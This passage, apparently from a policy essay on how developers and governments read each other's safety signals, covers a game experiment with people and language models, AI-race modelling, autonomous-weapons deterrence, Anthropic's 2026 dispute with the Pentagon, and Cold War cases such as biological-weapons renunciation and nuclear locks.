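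The clearest pattern came from a later, exploratory analysis, in which the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Part of this increase may reflect habits that a pair shared rather than one player's reaction to the other. When the analysis allowed each pair its own underlying rate of unsafe play, the estimate for players who had just chosen Safe themselves fell from 1.9 to 1.3 times and narrowly missed statistical significance.

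Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for the player's first-round choice. In a simpler analysis covering all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. That could be partly because unsafe choices put players ahead.

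In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Giving a model a risk-tolerant rather than a risk-averse persona raised its share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An older, smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22 per cent of the time, so a plausible choice does not prove that a model understood the game.

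These experiments can test whether seeing a competitor take risks is enough to make a player take more, without any reputation or regulation involved, but they cannot measure how strongly a company would react. Participants played for a few pounds, decided alone and saw every choice their opponent made. A company's staff, board and regulators may disagree, and its rivals mostly see its finished products. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment omits the shared disaster that gives Fudenberg and Koh's firms a reason to slow down together. Still, a competitor's unsafe conduct also triggers OpenAI's clause, so at least one company has written a similar response into its policy.

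### Which mistake does more harm

A developer can mistake a strict rival for a lax one, or a lax rival for a strict one. Which mistake does more harm depends on how far ahead the developer is. In the hostile race described earlier, a strict rival accepts a 20 per cent risk of disaster and a lax one accepts 80 per cent. Suppose the developer takes the smallest risk that it thinks will still let it win. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster, whoever wins.

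| Developer's lead | Strict rival, judged correctly | Strict rival, mistaken for lax | Lax rival, judged correctly | Lax rival, mistaken for strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

When the two developers are level, wrongly suspecting a careful rival of being lax quadruples the danger. A developer that wrongly trusts a lax rival loses the race, but the danger is unchanged because it could have won only by being equally reckless. When the developer has a large lead, misplaced trust is the worse mistake. The developer could have beaten the lax rival while taking a much smaller risk, but it is so careful that the rival overtakes it. In this example, the two mistakes are equally harmful at a lead of 0.4.

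Fudenberg and Koh's model leads to a similar conclusion when the firms are level. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so one firm racing is as dangerous as two. With a disaster rate of 0.15 and a one-year lag, a developer that races against a conditional pacer forgoes profit worth 0.63 years at the initial rate, while one that initially trusts a determined racer forgoes 0.64. The two mistakes cost the developer almost the same amount. Misplaced trust adds no danger for others because the rival was going to race anyway, but misplaced suspicion turns a safe outcome into one with about a 53 per cent chance of disaster within five years of the faster models' release.

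If OpenAI and Anthropic are as close in capability as their models' equal scores on the AI Security Institute's simulated attack suggest, unwarranted suspicion between them is probably more dangerous than unwarranted trust. Suspicion can also lead the rival to act in ways that seem to confirm it. Suppose two careful developers each copy what they think the other did last. If one misreads a careful decision as reckless, it takes a risk in the next round. The other copies that risk in the following round, and they keep alternating, with one of them taking a risk each round. The cycle would end if one of them then misread a reckless decision as careful.

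Trusting a rival is more dangerous when it leads a developer to stop checking what the rival does. A conditional pacer slows down because it expects its rival to notice and respond if it races. If it learned that the rival would never check, it would gain more from racing, worth 6.7 years of initial profit, than from pacing, worth 5.

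## What adopting or refusing autonomous weapons tells a rival

A company that releases a risky AI system usually wants its rivals to think the system is safe. A government that fields an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, may want its rivals to fear it. Fielding the weapon can show *resolve*, a willingness to fight or let a machine fight. It can also show carelessness about whether the weapon might attack the wrong target. A rival needs to know which it is facing, because it can avoid provoking a resolved government, but a careless one may start a war without provocation.

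### Resolve and carelessness look alike

Suppose an autonomous weapon has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake during a crisis. A government that is ready to fight would lose 20 in such a war and a reluctant one would lose 60, so fielding the weapon carries an expected loss of 2 for the first and 6 for the second. If looking resolved is worth 4, only the government that is ready to fight will field it. Fielding the weapon signals resolve because the risk of accidental war deters the reluctant government. Without that risk, the reluctant government could field it with the same expected loss as the ready one.

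Leaders of a reluctant government may expect to escape blame for a machine's mistake, and so count an accidental war as a loss of only 15. Their expected loss is then 1.5, so they field the weapon too. Suppose half of all governments are resolved, half are careless, the two traits are independent, and either is enough to make a government adopt the weapon. Three governments in four then adopt it. A rival that sees a government adopt the weapon should raise its estimate of the chance that the government is resolved from 50 to 67 per cent, and its estimate for carelessness by the same amount. If the rival then learns that the government is resolved, for example because that government has already sent troops, its estimate for carelessness falls back to 50 per cent.

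In this example, only a government that is both careful and reluctant to fight refuses the weapon. Refusing on safety grounds therefore makes a government look weak, which gives even careful governments a reason to adopt it.

States can also adopt autonomous weapons for internal political reasons. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, notes that the Chinese Communist Party's preference for central control makes it less likely to delegate decisions to machines, while its distrust of its own officers makes delegation more attractive. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, reports that more than half of China's top officers have lost their posts in purges since 2022. An American analyst might therefore mistake Chinese automation driven by distrust of officers for a sign of aggression.

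### Tying a government's hands with a machine

A threat to start a disastrous war is hard to believe, because the government that made it would have strong reasons not to carry it out. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can see that he must swerve himself to avoid a crash.

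In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) apply this argument to automated nuclear launch systems. The Soviet Union built a partly automated one. A computer will not hold back from a ruinous war unless someone has programmed it to. They add that automation never removes human choice completely, because people design the system, switch it on and may be able to override it.

This works only if the rival knows about the delegation and thinks the government cannot reverse it. Suppose a rival would gain 6 by crossing a border unopposed and lose 4 if it met resistance. It will cross if it thinks the chance of resistance is below 60 per cent. It is 80 per cent sure that the defender has set its weapons to autonomous mode, 80 per cent sure that nobody would then switch them off, and 90 per cent sure that they work. If the defender's soldiers would not fight without the machines, the chance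 of resistance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58 per cent, and the rival crosses. If the defender could prove that the weapons were in autonomous mode, the chance would rise to 72 per cent and the rival would not cross.

A defender that removed all three doubts would deter its rival without revealing anything about its resolve. A timid government could hand the decision to the same machine as a resolute one, so the rival would have to treat them alike. Like the very large penalties discussed earlier, the machine changes what a government will do without showing how resolute that government is.

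Sacks analyzes the possibilities using the example of a naval blockade of autonomous weapons, which the defender has programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes too close.

| | Rival believes the weapons will fire as announced | Rival is unsure what they will do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are predictable | Both sides know where the line is, and deterrence is at its most stable | The rival may cross a line that the defender really would enforce |
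| Weapons are unpredictable | The defender is bluffing, which works until the rival finds out | Neither side knows what will happen |

He concludes that a government should test its autonomous weapons openly so that rivals can see that they are reliable, but recognises that a rival watching the tests can also collect information about the technology. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) gives a further reason to doubt that governments will make their weapons predictable. He argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy weapon. Some unpredictability is therefore deliberate, and a rival who sees a weapon behave erratically in an exercise may be unable to tell whether its makers intended this or were careless. Sacks also cites a 2013 text from China's Academy of Military Science that recommends unpredictability as a way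 to strengthen deterrence.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable, using one sample of British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. The warning was either an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat with humans controlling the launch, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. Participants found both kinds of explicit threat more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also provided some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent.

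The public samples tended to find the automated threat more convincing, and they also thought it likelier to end in an accidental launch. The politicians did not share this second belief. If real decision-makers resemble the politicians, a government that automates its weapons may gain a reputation for resolve without a matching reputation for carelessness. Automated threats also worked against the country that made them, since members of the public who read one were more supportive of military spending, and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, than those who read an ambiguous threat. But participants simply read that the system was automated, whereas a real government would have to convince a suspicious enemy of this, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

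### Cheap weapons and costly signals

Autonomous weapons and drones also reduce the cost of fighting. In signalling theory, a signal is informative because it is costly, so a government that threatens to send machines should be less convincing than one that sends soldiers. During the Cold War, the United States stationed thousands of troops in Germany because their deaths would have drawn it into the fighting, even though they could not have won a ground war there.

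In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, Zegart (2014) argued that threats that risk little may now be more credible than threats that risk a lot. Sending ground troops puts lives, money and political support at risk, which shows that a government is willing to start a fight. But its public may tire of the losses, so the deployment is weak evidence of whether it will keep fighting. A government can fly drones for years without losing a pilot, and at much lower cost. Zegart put the price of a Reaper drone at about $12 million and a crewed F-35 fighter at $148 million or more.

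Zegart later surveyed 259 experienced foreign military officers attending the US National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she concluded that high-cost threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed. She argued that drones help a government coerce another by letting it sustain a long campaign, punish precisely and with near certainty, and make the war much more expensive for its opponent than for itself. Her argument applies mainly to a state with armed drones facing one without them. It also concerns future uncrewed fighter jets, which people may still pilot remotely, so it is evidence more about low-cost force than about letting a machine decide. The survey is also limited because the officers had nothing to lose if they misjudged a threat.

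Zegart's finding is compatible with signalling theory if we separate a threat's credibility from what it reveals about the government making it. Suppose a government would lose 10 in a bombing campaign with crewed aircraft and 2 in one with drones. A deeply committed government values its goal at 15 and a half-hearted one values it at 5. Only the committed government would carry out a threat to send crewed aircraft. Both would carry out a threat to send drones, so the target should believe that threat but cannot infer from it how much the government would endure if its losses grew.

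That difference matters most between equals. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that a state far stronger than its opponent can use these weapons to threaten it credibly without risking soldiers. Between states that can badly hurt each other, the weapons should have little effect on crises, and governments will still need signals that involve serious sacrifice, including those that deliberately put soldiers and civilians at risk. A powerful opponent can inflict heavy losses in any campaign that would otherwise involve few, so it wants to know what the other side will do after that happens.

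Some scholars doubt that drones coerce well even against weak opponents. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) quotes an article by Grieco and Hutto, who concluded that armed drones are poor tools of coercion in counterterrorism. Drones do serious harm to terrorist groups but make it harder to communicate clear threats and "assurances of restraint". A group needs to believe that the strikes will stop if it gives in, which is hard when drones can watch it constantly and kill at little risk to their owner. A safety signal is also an assurance of restraint, so these same features may make it harder for a state with armed drones to reassure a rival.

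### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame to explore how autonomous systems would affect deterrence and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation.

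Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy during the conflict to show resolve and commitment. Sacks sees this as a new way to signal, in which a government openly switches a weapon to autonomous operation so that humans no longer decide whether to respond. But a commander can reverse the switch, so it is a weaker commitment than throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The downside for the government is the risk of an accident while the weapon remains in that mode.

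In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, which Wong said happened "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". An opponent would have had trouble telling whether an attack was a deliberate signal or a fault. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A player might therefore offer a concession that the other side's weapons fail to recognise.

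The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody much cared, but the fighting eventually killed people, and Wong said it was "a different game after that". This fits RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, because an attacker that kills a crew has to expect a stronger response. However, players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment to an ally.

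RAND called the work exploratory, and one scenario cannot establish how often real governments would draw these inferences. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled set of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its forces, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. Knowing in general that a rival has automated may therefore matter less than seeing it change its systems' settings during a crisis. The two studies also measured different things, since RAND's players chose how to use their own autonomous systems and the CSIS players responded to a rival's.

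### Rules about human control

Governments can also try to signal that they are careful. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, described the January 2023 version as its first major update. Sacks summarises the 2012 text as requiring designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that allows people appropriate oversight of the use of force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and a foreign government cannot tell from the word "appropriate" what chance of a mistaken attack the Pentagon would accept, so the policy has the same gap as the AI companies' safety frameworks.

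Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive also does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. Such software can introduce errors into decisions to kill even when a person makes the final choice. A rival that read the directive as a complete statement of American caution would overlook these systems.

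In February 2023, the United States issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a set of non-binding norms. Two months later CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a good step but a unilateral statement that could "easily die on the vine" unless the US government worked to win allies' support. Dozens of governments later endorsed the declaration.

CSET's study of costly signals, which used military AI as one of its cases, classed unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and public promises to test AI models as ways for a government to tie its hands. It classed large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and alternative design principles for AI-enabled systems as reducible costs. The directive and the declaration both belong mainly in the first group, but they bind the United States only loosely, since the Pentagon can rewrite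 the directive and the declaration carries no penalty. A testing range is better evidence of care, because a government that never intended to test its weapons thoroughly would have little use for one.

CSET also warned that a government that sends several signals may contradict itself. The United States did so in January 2026. In a memo, according to Hiebert, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and foresaw AI agents taking part in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". A foreign analyst who compared the memo with the directive would have good reason to give the memo more weight, since it was newer and came with orders to act.

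The United States also changed its position at the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a blueprint for action at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final agreement, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused. A new American administration had taken office between the two summits. The reversal therefore looks like the type shift that Patell and Guest describe, in which a signal from one set of leaders is weak evidence about their successors.

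A refusal to sign can reveal more than a signature. Suppose 90 per cent of careful governments would sign a non-binding text, and 60 per cent of careless ones would also sign to look responsible. A rival that initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a government is careful should raise its estimate to only 60 per cent if the government signs, but lower it to 20 per cent if it refuses. These figures assume that governments refuse because they dislike the restrictions, but one that objects to international declarations in general might refuse to sign any text. Most of the leading military powers refused to sign at the summit, so it did little to help them tell each other apart.

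China's statements are even harder to interpret. Sacks notes that China called for a binding United Nations protocol against autonomous weapons in 2016, and a year later issued the AI development plan that underlies its own work on such weapons. Purchasing records are more useful. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that could pilot uncrewed combat vehicles and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The records show what the military wants to buy, but not how reliable a weapon must be before commanders may use it.

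### What a rival can verify

Arms control inspectors have usually checked physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for which experts built equipment that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions. Specialists from either side could check these measurements against an objective standard. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system will behave safely, and methods for examining neural networks' internals are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

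Human control is especially hard to verify because the same hardware can operate with or without it. Leys describes a common classification in which a person "in the loop" selects and approves each target, a person "on the loop" supervises a machine and can override it, and a weapon with nobody in the loop acts alone. The Phalanx gun, which American warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can be set to find and shoot them down automatically, because a missile could destroy the ship before a sailor approved the shot. A rival can photograph the gun but cannot see how the crew has set it. The amount of human control may also vary between tasks in a single mission and change during the mission.

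Even a rival with access to the software would not know how its operators use it. Leys recalls that American Patriot missile batteries shot at friendly forces during the Iraq War, and that their operators had learned to trust the system when threats required very fast reactions. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds provides little more protection than no person. Whether operators question the machine depends on their training, their workload and what happens to those who reject its recommendations.

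A second difficulty with inspection is that inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying, such as which weapons it has. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes this point from research by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare. The problem is severe for autonomous weapons, because an enemy that knew exactly how a weapon chose its targets could learn how to fool it. *The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about limits on the development of superintelligent AI, since a country could keep the computers that train such systems apart from those its military uses. With an autonomous weapon, the inspector would need to see the same targeting software that the owner needs to hide.

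A rival can still gather indirect evidence. If a military expects a weapon to keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link, the weapon must be able to choose targets without a person, whatever the official policy. Exercises show whether commanders leave operators time to refuse. Accidents may be the most informative evidence, for the reason given earlier about companies that have just received bad news. A government that withdraws a weapon after it fires on friendly troops shows that it will not accept the risk, while one that keeps the weapon in service shows that it either tolerates the risk or needs the weapon too badly to give it up.

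### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, a refusal by Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually clear decision to interpret. The US military was already using Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military decision-making. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) mentions reports that American forces had used Claude this way in Operation Absolute Resolve and in the war with Iran. According to Hiebert, Absolute Resolve was the January raid that seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in the Iran war Claude was used to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles.

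Anthropic would not license its models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. It said the second limit would last only until its models were reliable enough not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The Pentagon would not agree to either limit. On 27 February it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the company from doing business with the military's many contractors and suppliers. It also gave the armed forces six months to remove Anthropic's products. A few hours later, American forces were still relying on Claude in Iran, according to press reports that Hiebert cites.

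OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day. Its head of national security emphasised a technical limit: the military could use OpenAI's models only through the cloud. She argued that autonomous weapons need a model that runs on the device itself, so this restriction would keep OpenAI's models out of "weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware". The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days. xAI also supplied its Grok model to the military, and CSET mentions Pentagon agreements with seven major technology companies in all.

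OpenAI's restriction on where its models run makes the two companies' decisions harder to compare. If it works as described, OpenAI accepted much less risk from autonomous weapons than the headlines suggested, and the companies differed mainly over whether to rely on a contract or on engineering. But a model in the cloud can still choose targets for a weapon with a working data link. The restriction also doesn't prevent surveillance, since an agency can analyse people's messages in a data centre. Any protection against that would have to come from other terms.

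The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

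Anthropic set its two limits for different reasons. A more reliable model would remove its stated objection to autonomous weapons, which is consistent with a safety standard. The limit on mass surveillance is an ethical position, because greater reliability would make surveillance more effective but no more acceptable. The refusal therefore revealed both a safety standard and an ethical position, although Anthropic might have cited reliability as a polite way to express a moral objection to autonomous weapons. A rival could find out by watching whether Anthropic ever agrees to let the military test Claude for use in them.

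A rival can infer only a fairly wide range for Anthropic's safety standard from the refusal. If Anthropic knew how the military was using Claude, it accepted the risk of letting a model help plan lethal strikes while a person made the decisions, but rejected the risk of letting the same model make those decisions alone. A standard that accepts the first risk is not especially strict. ARI considers the spread of AI into such a wide range of military work a more urgent problem than full autonomy, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways think officials are wrong to assume that human judgement is unaffected when software recommends the targets.

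The refusal is stronger evidence that Anthropic would give up money to prevent harm to people other than its customers. Anthropic risked a large market, and a direct competitor took the business at once. The loss is evidence only to the extent that Anthropic expected it, and the publicity also brought the company new users. But a lax developer could not easily have predicted that the publicity would make up for losing the military and its contractors.

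A rival should still hesitate to generalise from this to Anthropic's other decisions. Three days before the designation, Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old general promise to pause. Keeping that promise might have lost the company its position in the AI race. In the same week, it kept a different commitment and lost a government customer as a result. Anthropic may be strict about what others do with its models and more flexible about how fast it builds them.

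The designation will also affect what outsiders can learn from later refusals. Suppose a military contract is worth 5 to a company, and a strict company counts the harm from an unreliable weapon as a loss of 12, while a lax one counts it as 2. The strict company refuses the contract and the lax one signs. If the government adds a penalty of 10 for refusing, a company that refuses loses 15, which is more than 12, so the strict company signs too. A company that still refused would show an exceptionally strong objection, but signing would no longer distinguish strict companies from lax ones.

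A foreign government could learn more about the Pentagon than about Anthropic from the dispute. The Pentagon had another supplier within a day, so Anthropic's limits did little to restrict American weapons. The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons suggested that it wanted to keep the option of using AI in a way that a supplier considered unsafe. It may not have planned to use that option, since a military can object to a contractor's veto on principle and still apply its own rules on human control. But Chinese planners cannot inspect how the Pentagon applies those rules, so they may prepare for it to use the option.

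## Cold War cases of restraint and safety devices read by the other side

People outside the Chinese government may not learn for decades what its planners concluded from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Enough time has passed since the Cold War for historians to compare some governments' decisions with how their rivals interpreted them, although much of the Soviet record is still secret.

### The United States gives up biological weapons

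On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and keep only defensive work, such as vaccines. He said the weapons had unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable effects and could cause global epidemics. By the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stockpile and was handing former weapons laboratories to cancer researchers. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that American and foreign journalists witnessed the disposal.

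A Soviet observer could have concluded that Washington now found these weapons too dangerous to keep, which would have revealed something about its safety standard. But the Americans might also have decided that the weapons were useless to a country with nuclear ones, or moved the work somewhere less visible. Zilinskas cites a lack of military usefulness as a reason for the decision, and a government gives up little by destroying weapons it has no use for. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, may not have thought of it as much of a sacrifice, since neither mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

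Soviet leaders, by contrast, approved a massive expansion of their own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Scientists were to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. The new programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order. The Soviet Union nevertheless signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972, and violated it from when it took effect in 1975.

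In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, toured former American weapons facilities. The facilities' conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. A reporter for *Science* wondered whether the visitors still suspected secret weapons research. The Soviets had made their decision at least seven months earlier, so even a thorough inspection would have come too late to prevent it.

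Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Those who had worked in secret laboratories all recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The KGB usually said that the Americans had closed their military laboratories but passed the work to universities and companies. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was untrue, because they could see the raw reports, but they did not necessarily tell the officers and civilians who made decisions. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money for weapons.

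Some influential people also had reasons to encourage the suspicion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern biology and knew that the leadership funded weapons more readily than medicines. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing biological programme, which some of his colleagues considered useless. Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may have strengthened those colleagues' case, and that Smirnov probably responded by insisting that the Americans had lied. Officials could therefore cite Nixon's decision as a reason to abolish the Soviet programme or to expand it, depending on whether they believed him.

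American openness may have added to the confusion. In 1970 a US Army journal led with an article on "ethnic weapons", which would harm only certain populations. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may have assumed that the US government approved of it too.

The United States also lied to make its programme look active. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception had stopped by mid-year.

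Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did, and the two leading experts have given different answers. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it had a programme. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they date from at least fifteen years after the decision.

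Even a fully convincing renunciation might not have stopped the expansion. Zilinskas lists six factors behind it, and only one rests directly on the claim that the Americans were doing similar work. The others include the military's desire for any new Western technology and a good chance of keeping the programme secret. Many of the scientists thought the weapons were meant for China. If they were right, American restraint removed little of the reason for building them. This is partly guesswork, because the documents from the time are still classified and the scientists were not senior enough to know how the leadership had decided.

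Still, the case shows why closing a laboratory is weak evidence when the work could continue elsewhere. Suppose Soviet leaders initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the United States would stop. A government that meant to stop would always convert its laboratories, and one that was hiding its work might do so 80 per cent of the time as cover. Seeing the conversion would then raise the leaders' belief only to about 35 per cent. A long search that found nothing would have been stronger evidence. Leitenberg says that Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992. If a real programme had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered each year, twenty years without a discovery would have raised the leaders' belief from 35 per cent to more than 80 per cent. But leaders can draw this inference only if the people searching admit to them that they have found nothing.

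Western governments had the same trouble judging Soviet restraint. American and Soviet negotiators had dropped on-site verification from Britain's draft of the treaty, so the Soviet Union gave up little by signing, and nobody could check whether it complied. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk raised suspicions, but the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials then raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which the leadership debated how to keep up the deception.

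### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962) committed the United States to buying these devices for all its nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The government wanted to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent what a document released by the National Security Archive calls "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

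Kennedy halted deliveries of nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks. The locks therefore made further deployments easier to accept, much as better safeguards let an AI developer release a more capable model. A Soviet analyst who learned of the locks could infer that each weapon had become less risky, but not how much risk Kennedy was willing to accept.

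The locks had a military drawback. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and a government that cared mostly about firing quickly would have disliked the locks more than a cautious one would. Installing them could therefore, in principle, distinguish a strict government from a lax one, but a Soviet observer could not see whether a particular bomb had a lock.

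The United States decided to publicise the locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them at an arms control symposium in Michigan, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. He explained the principle but kept the designs and codes secret. The Soviet Union could infer little from the disclosure about how careful the Americans were, because even a government that was careless with its own weapons would want its enemy's weapons to be secure against a rogue officer.

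Sharing a safety device can also make a rival's adoption of it less informative. Suppose a strict government values the protection at 6 and a lax one values it at 3. If inventing and using a lock costs 5, only the strict government will have one. If another country's disclosure cuts the cost to 2, both will. The world is safer, but observers can no longer take a lock as proof that its owner is strict.

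The Soviet Union at first relied more on storing warheads separately under guard, but later fitted locks to its own weapons. It is hard to tell whether McNaughton's speech influenced this decision. He gave it less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Fidel Castro urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded Cuba. That alone gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to tighten their control. There is even less evidence about whether the American locks made Soviet leaders think the United States was more cautious, so this case supports sharing safety technology more than it supports the idea that sharing reveals a safety standard.

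The protection a lock gives also depends on how its owner uses it. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force kept a similar launch lock on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that it would not slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, a Soviet inspector who had seen the lock but didn't know the code would have greatly overestimated American caution.

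### A retaliation system nobody announced

Perimeter, which Westerners nicknamed Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for striking back after an American attack had killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985. Commanders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. According to most accounts, those officers made the final decision, which makes the system semi-automatic, but according to some, it could also act without them.

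The Soviet government never announced Perimeter. Blair described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. How much American intelligence agencies knew about it before then is unclear, but anyone who did not know about the system could not have been deterred by it.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem of keeping a deterrent secret with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but does not reveal it until an attack is under way. Suppose a government will attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 20 per cent. It believes that killing the enemy's leaders would reduce the chance to 15 per cent, but because of a secret retaliation system, the actual chance is 90 per cent. The government attacks and is probably destroyed,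 though it would not have attacked if it had known about the system.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, because submarines of its class normally had none. The captain spoke of preparing the torpedo for launch, and a senior officer on board talked him out of it. Because the Soviet navy had gone to great lengths to hide the torpedo, its presence did not make the Americans more careful.

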